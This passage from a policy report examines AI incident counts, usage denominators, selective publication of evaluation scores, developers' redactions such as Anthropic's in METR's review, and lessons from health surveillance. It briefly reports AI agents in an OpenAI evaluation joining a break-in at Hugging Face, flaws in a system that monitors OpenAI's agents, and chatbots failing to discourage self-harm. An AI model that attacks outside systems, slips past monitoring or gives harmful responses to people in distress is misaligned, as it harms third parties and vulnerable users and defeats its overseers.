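The reason code should come from a short fixed list, with separate codes for late information, copying errors, scoring errors, changes to the product and changes of wording. Analysts could then count how often a developer uses each code. A code such as "improved accuracy" would be useless because it could cover almost any edit. A developer could still choose a misleading code, so the entry also needs evidence that someone can check.

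The author field should at least identify the team, because readers should interpret a correction from the people who ran the test differently from one that the legal or communications department requested. The date someone found the problem would show how long the developer left a known error in place.

The outside copy is the most important item, because a company could fill in all the others itself and omit an edit. Some outsiders already keep such copies. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, captured Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 system card on 8 July 2026 and again on 14 July. It published a hash of each file, so if anyone alters a stored file, its hash will no longer match the published one.

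ConductAtlas reported 251 changed sentences, but said the changes added a changelog and adjusted spacing, punctuation and page layout. It found no apparent change to the safety findings. It also warned that the two PDFs could not be compared as text. A hash can prove that a document changed, but it can't show whether the change affected only punctuation or a risk assessment. With structured records, software could list the exact fields that differed.

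A rule against deletion is not always right, because an early incident report might name a victim or include instructions for repeating an attack. The developer could instead remove the passage and record the date, the reason and a hash of the original in the public log, while a regulator or independent evaluator keeps the full text. In a dispute, the regulator or evaluator could confirm what the first version contained without publishing it.

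## Can incident counts show whether AI is getting more dangerous?

Even a database that records every correction and late report can mislead people who treat its totals as a measure of risk. The total depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and how likely someone is to record that harm:

recorded incidents = uses × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

In these invented figures, the recorded total doubles for three different reasons:

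| | Uses | Harmful incidents per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Second year, if use grew | 400 million | 4 | 12.5% | 200 |
| Second year, if AI became riskier | 100 million | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| Second year, if reporting improved | 100 million | 10 | 20% | 200 |

If use grows fivefold while each use becomes 60% less likely to cause harm, the number of incidents in a database can still double. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

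Total harm can also rise while each use becomes safer. In the same row, the real number of incidents rose from 1,000 to 1,600. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot mainly needs the risk per use, while a health service planning for the consequences needs the total.

### Sorting incidents into phases

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper by Abraham, Chen and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to separate these causes with methods from disease surveillance. It adjusts recent monthly counts for late reports, as a nowcast does, and divides incidents by a measure of exposure where one was available. It also sorts each month into one of six phases, meant to tell officials whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or established.

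The phase depends on how a month's incident count compares with the average and whether incidents have been rising. A month with no incidents is "no evidenced occurrence", and a month in a rising trend is "rapid expansion". A steady level is "endemic mitigated" if it is near the average and "endemic unmitigated" if it is well above it. The rules for self-driving cars use no information about safeguards, although these last two labels sound like findings about them. A small change in the threshold moved 26 of 128 months from one of these two labels to the other.

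The researchers tested whether news reports could identify the right phase, using self-driving car incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which relies largely on such reports. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, belongs to the organisation that runs AIID, so the paper's harsh verdict on the database's counts comes partly from inside that organisation.

### California's collision and mileage reports

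The test needed a record that didn't depend on the press, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had one. During the study, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required companies testing self-driving cars to report, within 10 days, any collision that damaged property or hurt someone. Companies also had to report their test cars' autonomous mileage each year.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV's only formal sanction against a company that broke the rules was to suspend or revoke its permit, and that the department seldom did this. It used the sanction against Cruise in 2023, after claims that the company had misrepresented a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

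These duties covered testing but not commercial service. Companies sent the DMV crash reports from commercial driving anyway, but the annual mileage reports left those miles out. Abraham and colleagues counted 23.4 million autonomous miles in California between December 2020 and November 2024. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The periods only partly overlap, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the number of missing miles, but the study clearly missed a lot of driving.

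California DMV rules adopted in April 2026 require crash and mileage data from testing and commercial service. Companies with testing permits must also send collision reports as CSV files and tell the department when they have had no collisions. Polio programmes ask clinics for the same kind of zero report.

### How well did the news match the official reports?

AIID had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 collision reports. The two series barely rose and fell together, so AIID's smaller counts were also a poor guide to the trend in DMV reports. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

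The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Abraham and colleagues summarise this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

This number makes the news records look slightly worse than they are. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, so those months were labelled "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the DMV series had that label, so those 46 months could not match, and agreement could not exceed 39 of 85 months, or 46%. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months. That is a third, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance, but it is still too poor a match to guide policy.

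The two sources also cover different events. AIID includes incidents outside California, as well as near misses and software problems that would not produce a collision report. Some of the disagreement would therefore remain even if journalists covered every crash.

Cruise provides the clearest evidence that press attention distorts the count. After the company stopped driving in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But AIID's measure of risk rose over the next six months because the suspension attracted so much coverage.

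The paper contains some errors. It describes the comparison as covering 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span 74. The percentages fit 85 months, which would require a start in February 2018. The paper also gives the range of monthly DMV collisions as 0 to 22 while saying that every month had at least one. These errors probably don't change the broad finding, since the correlation is so weak, but the exact kappa is less certain than its three decimal places suggest.

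### What expert readers recovered

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can learn more from AIID than a statistical program can. They excluded small trials outside California, as well as Tesla incidents, because a human was supervising the car. They read the remaining reports and identified three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023.

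The two Cruise dates roughly match the December 2021 and August 2023 shifts that an algorithm found in the DMV collision data. The algorithm missed both shifts when it used AIID's counts. The match is encouraging, but the researchers read the news reports themselves and already had the DMV data. A fairer test would give the reports to outside experts who had not seen that data.

The readers also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, and therefore that changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. That may be reasonable for self-driving cars, but it assumes an answer to whether the technology is getting more dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that the method found changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk.

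### The rate per mile

With mileage data, researchers should be able to measure that risk directly. Over the four years with such data, the number of AIID incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 a month. The researchers suggest that growth in driving, rather than rising risk, explains the number of incidents.

The evidence for a falling rate is weak. The p-value was 0.274, so if the rate had no real trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The calculation also used only 39 incidents, although the researchers had 793 official collision reports that they could have used. Because all 39 incidents came from AIID, press attention still affected the rate, even though it was adjusted for mileage.

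The missing commercial miles bias the result in the other direction. A crash in a commercial robotaxi could count as an incident, but the mileage total did not include the car's miles. As commercial service grew, this would have inflated the rate more and more, so the real fall may have been steeper. With the new California data, researchers should be able to calculate official collisions per mile for all driving.

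### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody reports how much people use tools for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people, because anyone can download the software and run it privately. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents in AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate exposure, they used stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are roughly like bookmarks. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every two years, because old tools fall out of use.

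They then modeled how many incidents to expect each month, given the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and the trend over time. They counted incidents above that number as excess risk. They found that this excess rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas the raw count surged only in 2023.

Stars are a poor measure of use. Someone can star a tool and never open it, or download it without leaving a star and make thousands of fakes. The eight projects also don't include commercial apps and websites, which are easier for most people to use. Stars may show roughly when free tools became popular, but not how many deepfakes people made.

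This choice strongly affects the result at the end of the series. AIID recorded an average of 13.2 deepfake incidents a month from February to September 2025, the highest rate in the data, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had also grown. Either each use of the tools had become less harmful, or stars had grown faster than use. The researchers don't choose between these explanations, and their data can't show which is right.

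The model also includes a trend, so if deepfakes became steadily more harmful each year, it would treat much of that rise as expected and exclude it from the excess. The date of the change is uncertain too. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different rates of decay for old stars, the main break moved from March 2022 to February 2022 or September 2021. They link the March date to the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub in 2023.

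The labels are no more certain, because the six-phase rules classify the period since March 2022 as "endemic mitigated", while a simpler set of rules in the same paper classifies it as "endemic unmitigated". The researchers prefer the second label because they found no policy that had brought a lasting reduction in risk. It seems safe to conclude that recorded deepfake incidents became much more common, but it is unknown whether each use became more dangerous.

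### What should count as exposure for a general-purpose model?

A chatbot or agent has several possible equivalents of a mile, and each suits different harms:

| Measure | Harms it suits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up over time, such as emotional dependence | Someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone who talks to the chatbot all day |
| Conversations | Dangerous advice | A conversation may contain one message or thousands |
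| Tokens | Harms that can occur in any piece of output | A model that reasons at greater length produces more tokens without helping more people |
| Agent hours | Damage from unsupervised actions | A faster agent can do more damage in an hour |

The choice of denominator can greatly change the rate. Santoro points out that an AI system may produce hundreds of outputs during one hospital stay. If the system contributes to 10 injuries in 1,000 stays and produces 300 outputs per stay, the rate is 1 injury per 100 stays, or 1 per 30,000 outputs. Both rates are correct, but a reader who saw only the second would probably think the system was much safer.

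Exposure should also be specific to the harm. For dangerous medical advice, the best denominator is the number of conversations about health, since requests to fix code create no opportunity for that harm. If coding requests grew quickly, the rate across all conversations would fall even if the medical advice stayed just as bad.

Deliberate misuse is harder to measure. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, could not determine a trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. Three of the researchers also worked on the study of self-driving cars and deepfakes, so the two papers share some assumptions.

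### A rate for chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues did produce an estimate for one serious harm. They asked how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users sought support:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
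| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

By this estimate, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of harmful responses grew by about 1.6 million.

The calculation starts with the number of weekly ChatGPT users, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers scaled these figures to cover other chatbots and kept only American users. OpenAI had said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the researchers applied that share to every month and chatbot. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the responses were harmful. Their estimate was 60% until July 2025, falling to 8% by the end of that year.

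The estimate is fragile because it relies heavily on one company's data. If the share of users in distress changed between 2024 and 2025, or was higher on companion apps popular with teenagers, the exposure figures would be wrong. The tests also used especially difficult conversations, so the 60% probably overstates how often ChatGPT responded badly in ordinary use. After allowing for rough uncertainty in the figures, the researchers gave a 59% probability that use was rising while the risk per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both were rising. In the remaining cases, the trend was too unclear to classify.

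Incident counts would have given a much more alarming picture. Matching entries in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news reports, rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. These cases still set a minimum for the amount of harm, and engineers can learn from their details what went wrong, but there are too few to show a trend.

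### Who has the usage figures?

Developers can count the users, conversations and tokens on their own services. They know less about the use of products that other companies build on their models, because they may see the tokens but not the users. Nobody has a complete count of the use of a model that anyone can download.

Some developers publish user numbers, and OpenAI's 0.15% figure shows that a company can also measure exposure to a particular harm. But companies publish such figures only occasionally. Mengesha and colleagues report that Google had not published an equivalent for Gemini by May 2026. They found that usage data for most AI harms either don't exist or aren't public. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these data private.

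The rules on AI incidents provide little information about usage. California's SB 53 does not require incident reports to include it, and it is not among the nine items in the EU's Code of Practice. The OECD's criteria include breadth of deployment, but only as an optional field. The EU's Digital Services Act does require online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months, and OpenAI has published figures for ChatGPT's search feature. These figures help show how widely people use the product, but not how many of them ask about self-harm or give an agent access to their email.

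Each quarter, a developer could send a regulator a short usage report with the number of users, conversations and agent hours for each major product, along with the number of conversations in a few high-risk categories. The regulator could then publish rates without revealing each company's totals. The categories would need written definitions, much like case definitions.

### How many tests lie behind each result?

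Evaluation scores usually come with one denominator, the number of questions. Developers often don't report how many tests they ran to get a result they were willing to publish.

Suppose a model can answer 70% of a large pool of questions, and each test draws 100 of them at random. Scores will typically vary by about 4.6 percentage points from test to test. A developer that runs one test should expect a score of about 70%, but if it runs 10 and publishes the best score, it should expect about 77% with the same model.

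The problem can be worse in safety tests. If a test detects a dangerous behaviour only half the time, and a developer runs it five times, there is a 97% chance that at least one run will miss the behaviour. Publishing only that run would be accurate but badly misleading. Likewise, one successful attack on a model's safeguards in 10 attempts suggests much weaker safeguards than one in 10,000.

In the Hugging Face break-in, about 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack, which suggests that the behaviour was common among them. But to estimate how often such evaluations go wrong, researchers would need to know how many similar evaluations OpenAI had run without a break-in.

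An evaluation record should therefore include the number of complete runs, how many versions of the model and scaffold the developer tried, and how it chose the published result. Counting runs should be easy for a developer that uses Inspect, which logs even failed tests. Shared databases can't supply this number. Every Eval Ever has a record for each submitted run, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a company did other runs and didn't submit them.

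## What do competing developers leave out or reframe?

AI developers know much more about their tests, incidents and users than outsiders do, and they have several reasons to keep that information private. A schema can include fields for it, but developers still decide which tests to run, how to describe the results and when to publish them.

### Reasons to keep failures private

Legal liability can discourage a company from writing down an incident. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that an incident record documents a harm, which people who sue for damages have to establish. Through a process called discovery, their lawyers can demand relevant internal documents, so a careful account of what went wrong and why could become evidence against the company that wrote it. Technology companies already face lawsuits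 over harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome.

McGregor adds that many companies record user complaints, bugs and flaws in their models but don't call them harms or incidents. An outsider who asked such a company for its incident records might get very few, even if its engineers had fixed hundreds of problems. McGregor is drawing on eight years of running the database, not on a survey of companies, so his account explains the incentive better than it shows how often lawyers stop a report.

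Concern for reputation can also discourage disclosure, though not always. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research just as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. That finding could worry regulators but attract investors. Reports of failures have a less ambiguous effect on reputation, since they rarely attract customers.

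Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as training methods and forecasts of what their next model will do. This is a good reason to withhold some research data, but it doesn't extend well to basic test settings, because a test's temperature setting reveals almost nothing about how the company built the model.

Even a report with no secrets can help a rival. The rival can quote it to customers, learn which failures to avoid without paying for the investigation, and publish nothing in return.

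### What happens if only one company discloses

Suppose there are two developers, A and B. Each company's disclosures are worth 2 points to both of them, because both learn from the failures and the public trusts the industry more. Disclosing costs a company 3 points in lawsuits and lost customers. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A: 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. B: 1 | A: 2 − 3 = −1. B: 2 |
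| A withholds | A: 2. B: −1 | A: 0. B: 0 |

Each company gets 1 point if both disclose and 0 if both withhold, so both prefer mutual disclosure. But whatever B does, A gains a point by withholding. It gets 2 instead of 1 if B discloses, and 0 instead of −1 if B withholds. The same is true for B, so both withhold.

The outcome depends on why disclosure hurts a company. If the harm comes mainly from looking worse than a silent competitor, it shrinks when the competitor discloses too. Suppose it falls from 3 points to 1. Each company then gets 3 points if both disclose, which is better than the 2 it would get by withholding. A would disclose if it trusted B to do the same, but it would still lose by disclosing alone.

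A company's legal liability doesn't shrink when its rivals also disclose, because a plaintiff can use the company's records whether or not its rivals keep any. Trust between companies might therefore be enough to get more evaluation results published, but it probably wouldn't produce detailed accounts of injuries. Real developers also decide repeatedly whether to disclose, so they could punish a rival for withholding information by withholding their own. But they would have to notice that the rival was withholding it, and a month with unreported incidents looks the same as a month with none.

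The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from the evaluator METR came closer to joint disclosure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then one public report. No company had to disclose before the others, but each still decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish.

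### Comparing developers' reports with outsiders' reports

The audit by Reuel and colleagues gives some direct evidence about evaluation results. They grouped results by model and benchmark, pairing GPT-5 with a particular maths test, for example. Of the 49,865 pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, and 180 (fewer than 1 in 250) had results from both the developer and an independent evaluator.

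On those 180 pairs, the developers' entries contained on average 0.0% of the basic reproducibility fields (temperature and maximum answer length), compared with 16.6% for the independent evaluators' entries.

Both sides tested the same models on the same benchmarks, so the developers' blanks can't be due to their choosing more obscure tests. But the 0.0% figure doesn't prove that developers hid the settings. Volunteers copied many of the developers' scores into the database and may have missed some settings, while some independent results came from harnesses that log settings automatically. At 16.6%, the independent evaluators' entries also lacked most of the information.

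Developers were the only source for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. It is reassuring that outsiders test safety so often, but agent scores are among the results that most need independent checks because they depend heavily on the scaffold.

The clearest public example of a developer choosing which score to publish comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that put it in second place. A note in the announcement disclosed that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

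Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 release. The rules let companies do this and publish only the scores they wanted. Even if 27 variants are equally good, the best score among them will on average be about two standard errors too high. The leaderboard's operators disputed some of the paper's claims. The case also doesn't show how common the practice is on tests that companies run themselves, where outsiders have no log to examine.

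### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's public statements with its private data. METR did so between August and October 2026, while investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

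METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Part of the evidence was a combined index of benchmark scores, and the answer varied with the comparison:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
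| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts for a future model, and details of bottlenecks that might slow the research. Anthropic said it removed these details because they were confidential and could help its competitors move faster.

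METR kept the right to disclose when a redaction affected its findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what that evidence showed. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also reported that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

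A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report on the company. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter of 4 December (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to Parliament in private.

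METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate there just below a factor of 2 and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

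"Not yet twice as fast" is literally true of 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a lower number. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and judged that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A field for the estimate and its range would have helped more here than a ban on false statements.

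Evidence can also be missing without any visible redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey whose results the company only summarised. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

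### What a schema would expose

These cases involve several different practices, and a shared schema would help with some much more than others:

| What the developer does | Effect of a shared schema |
|---|---|
| Withholds information | Exposes a blank field, but leaves a missing record untouched |
| Delays publication | Exposes the delay afterwards, if the record has the right dates |
| Chooses a convenient definition | Exposes it if the record cites the definition, and otherwise makes it look tidier |
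| Chooses a convenient test | Makes it look tidier |
| Chooses a convenient comparison | Exposes it if other companies' records are available |

If a schema has separate codes for "unknown", "not measured" and "redacted", an analyst can count how often each company uses them. METR's table did something similar in prose. But if a company never files a record, the analyst has no codes to count.

Brinsa points out that METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. If a public record included that date and the release date, anyone could work out how long the company had used a model before the public heard of it. But the information would come too late for anyone who needed to act during those months.

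Definitions cause more trouble. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that under the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration plausibly comes from AI. This definition was new, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the update. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the company had replaced simpler statements of its thresholds with more detailed ones.

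Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. A field that recorded only whether the threshold was met would have hidden all of this. The disclosure would also have needed to include the version of the policy, the estimate, and whether the company was relying on observation or expectation.

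A schema is least useful when a company has picked which test to report. Suppose a developer tries 27 versions of a model and publishes a complete record of the best one, including the temperature, the harness and every answer, while an honest evaluator tests one version and forgets to record the temperature. The developer's record would score higher for completeness, although its result is more misleading.

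Companies can also choose their testers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A record of completed tests would not show such a refusal unless the schema included a field for declined tests.

Common formats are most useful for comparisons. Someone who saw only that Anthropic's progress had accelerated 1.9-fold could not work out that the figure was 1.4 when METR included every company's models. If every company published dated scores in one format, readers could choose their own baseline. The choice may still be difficult. METR suggested that the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

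### Health officials also have reasons to hide bad news

Health agencies can be self-interested, just as companies can. The first known patient with SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) fell ill in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. Provincial investigators described the disease in a confidential report in January 2003, but China did not give WHO figures until 11 February, when it reported 305 cases and five deaths. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

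In early April 2003, China's health minister said that Beijing had 12 SARS cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that one army hospital alone had 60. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339 and dismissed both the minister and the city's mayor. Military hospitals had not been reporting their patients to the city's health authorities, so the city's records would have missed those patients even if they had been filled in perfectly.

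During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials could make their figures look better by choosing what to count. Until January 2021, New York State's published figure for nursing home deaths left out residents who had died after moving to a hospital. When the state's attorney general criticised this, the health department released data that added more than 3,800 deaths and raised the nursing home total by more than 40%. The state's overall death toll had already included these deaths, but the narrower count made New York's nursing homes look better beside those of states that counted hospital deaths.

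In December 2022, as China lifted its restrictions, it counted deaths as COVID-19 deaths only if the person died of pneumonia or respiratory failure caused by the virus. WHO criticised this definition as too narrow. In January, China reported 59,938 hospital deaths over about five weeks, of which 5,503 were from respiratory failure. The other 91% were people who had underlying illnesses as well as COVID-19.

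These officials were protecting their careers, their governments' reputations, and tourism and trade, much as a company protects its sales. Their methods were also similar to a company's: secrecy and delay in 2003, and a narrow definition in the later cases. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Dutch authorities then found the variant in samples they had taken before South Africa's announcement. The bans penalized the country that had looked hardest and reported first, and company A faces nearly the same disincentive when it discloses alone.

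Health officials have much less need for trade secrets than AI developers do, because explaining how a disease spreads doesn't help a neighbouring province compete with them, and the neighbour benefits directly from the warning. Attempts to hide an epidemic also tend to fail within weeks or months, because patients travel, doctors talk and foreign laboratories run their own tests. A failure inside an AI company may leave traces only in the company's own logs, so outsiders might never discover a result that the developer chose not to publish.

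### The case for holding information back

Some secrecy protects the public, because an incident report that explained exactly how someone got a chatbot to help with a weapon could let other people do the same. The company could leave out those steps and still publish the date, the model, the type of harm and whether it had fixed the problem.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is harder to judge. If AI is advancing dangerously fast, publishing the methods that doubled one company's pace could make the situation worse. The concern is consistent with chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. White's letter describes the information as highly commercially sensitive and says it could accelerate other developers, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. Neither reason explains very well why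 a committee couldn't see the evidence in confidence, although every additional reader increases the chance of a leak.

Companies can also fairly complain that candour makes them look worse than competitors who say little. Anthropic's 186-page August report disclosed a previously missed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. A competitor that never checked for such a gap would have had nothing to disclose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, noted that discovering the gap led the company to retroactively revise its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

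Critics can list Anthropic's redactions in METR's investigation because the company gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access" and allowed it to report that evidence was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the report was not possible otherwise. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI and reported vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. A ranking of developers by the number of published problems would put both companies below one that had never admitted an outside evaluator.

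## What has made interested parties report truthfully?

Like AI developers, the people who know most about outbreaks, side effects and crashes have reasons to keep them private, because these events tend to embarrass them. Governments have tried to get honest reports through deadlines, fines, inspections, immunity and second sources of information, and some of these have worked much better than others.

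### Countries reporting their own outbreaks

The International Health Regulations (2005) are binding rules on how countries report outbreaks. WHO's members adopted them two years after SARS, which China had been slow to report. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that a government has 48 hours to assess a worrying event. If the event could become an international emergency, it then has 24 hours to notify WHO. The current rules, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), also require follow-up details including, where possible, the case definition, laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.

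The 24 hours start only when the government has assessed the event, so a government can avoid the deadline by not assessing it. The IHR therefore let WHO use other sources, such as news reports. WHO has to ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request.

WHO used this power at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its staff saw a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked China for information the next day, and China replied on 3 January. The reply was late, but WHO didn't have to wait for China to volunteer the news. The power was less useful for learning how bad the outbreak was. According to *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, local delays in reporting the outbreak's existence and extent held up the global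 response by several weeks.

Governments often miss the 24-hour deadline for responding to WHO's verification requests, and none is fined for being late. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that WHO sent 255 requests in 2025 and got a response to 61% of them within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, says WHO's annual report didn't explain what happened to the other 100 or so. Medicus Mundi International, a network of health organisations, made the same complaint at the 2026 World Health Assembly. An acknowledgement alone meets the deadline, so the 61% may overstate how often WHO learned something useful within a day. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) also noted delays in both notification and verification in 2023.

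Reporting has become faster over the longer term. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* found that the time to discover an outbreak fell by an average of 5.5% a year, and the time until WHO verified it by 2.1% a year. But the IHR took effect only in 2007, and the internet was spreading throughout the period, so it is hard to say how much the rules contributed.

Amendments that took effect for most countries in September 2025 kept the 24-hour deadlines but changed what happens when a government won't cooperate. If a government turns down WHO's offer to help assess an event and the risk is serious enough, WHO now "should" share what it knows with other countries, where the old wording was "may". The same change in wording applies to governments consulting WHO about events they don't yet understand well enough to notify. A new committee of member states will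 support compliance, but it can't punish anyone. Eleven countries rejected the amendments, including the United States, which is therefore not bound by them (South Centre, 2025).

The IHR also offer governments some confidentiality in return for candour. WHO generally can't pass a notification on to all other countries until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met another listed condition. It can then inform the public too, but only if other information about the event is already public. This gives a government a little time before its neighbours ban its flights, but it also leaves those neighbours uninformed for a while.

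The most useful part of the IHR for AI is the power to ask questions based on someone else's report. With a similar power, a regulator that heard about an incident from a customer, a journalist or a victim such as Hugging Face could require the developer to confirm or deny it within a day. This would do little about failures that never leave the company, because outsiders would have nothing to report.

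### Drug side effects

Drug companies must report a serious side effect that isn't on the drug's label to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning of it. They use an international format called E2B, which regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan developed with the industry. A valid report needs only a patient, a person reporting, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The company doesn't have to establish that the drug caused the reaction, and under US rules, sending a report is not an admission that it did.

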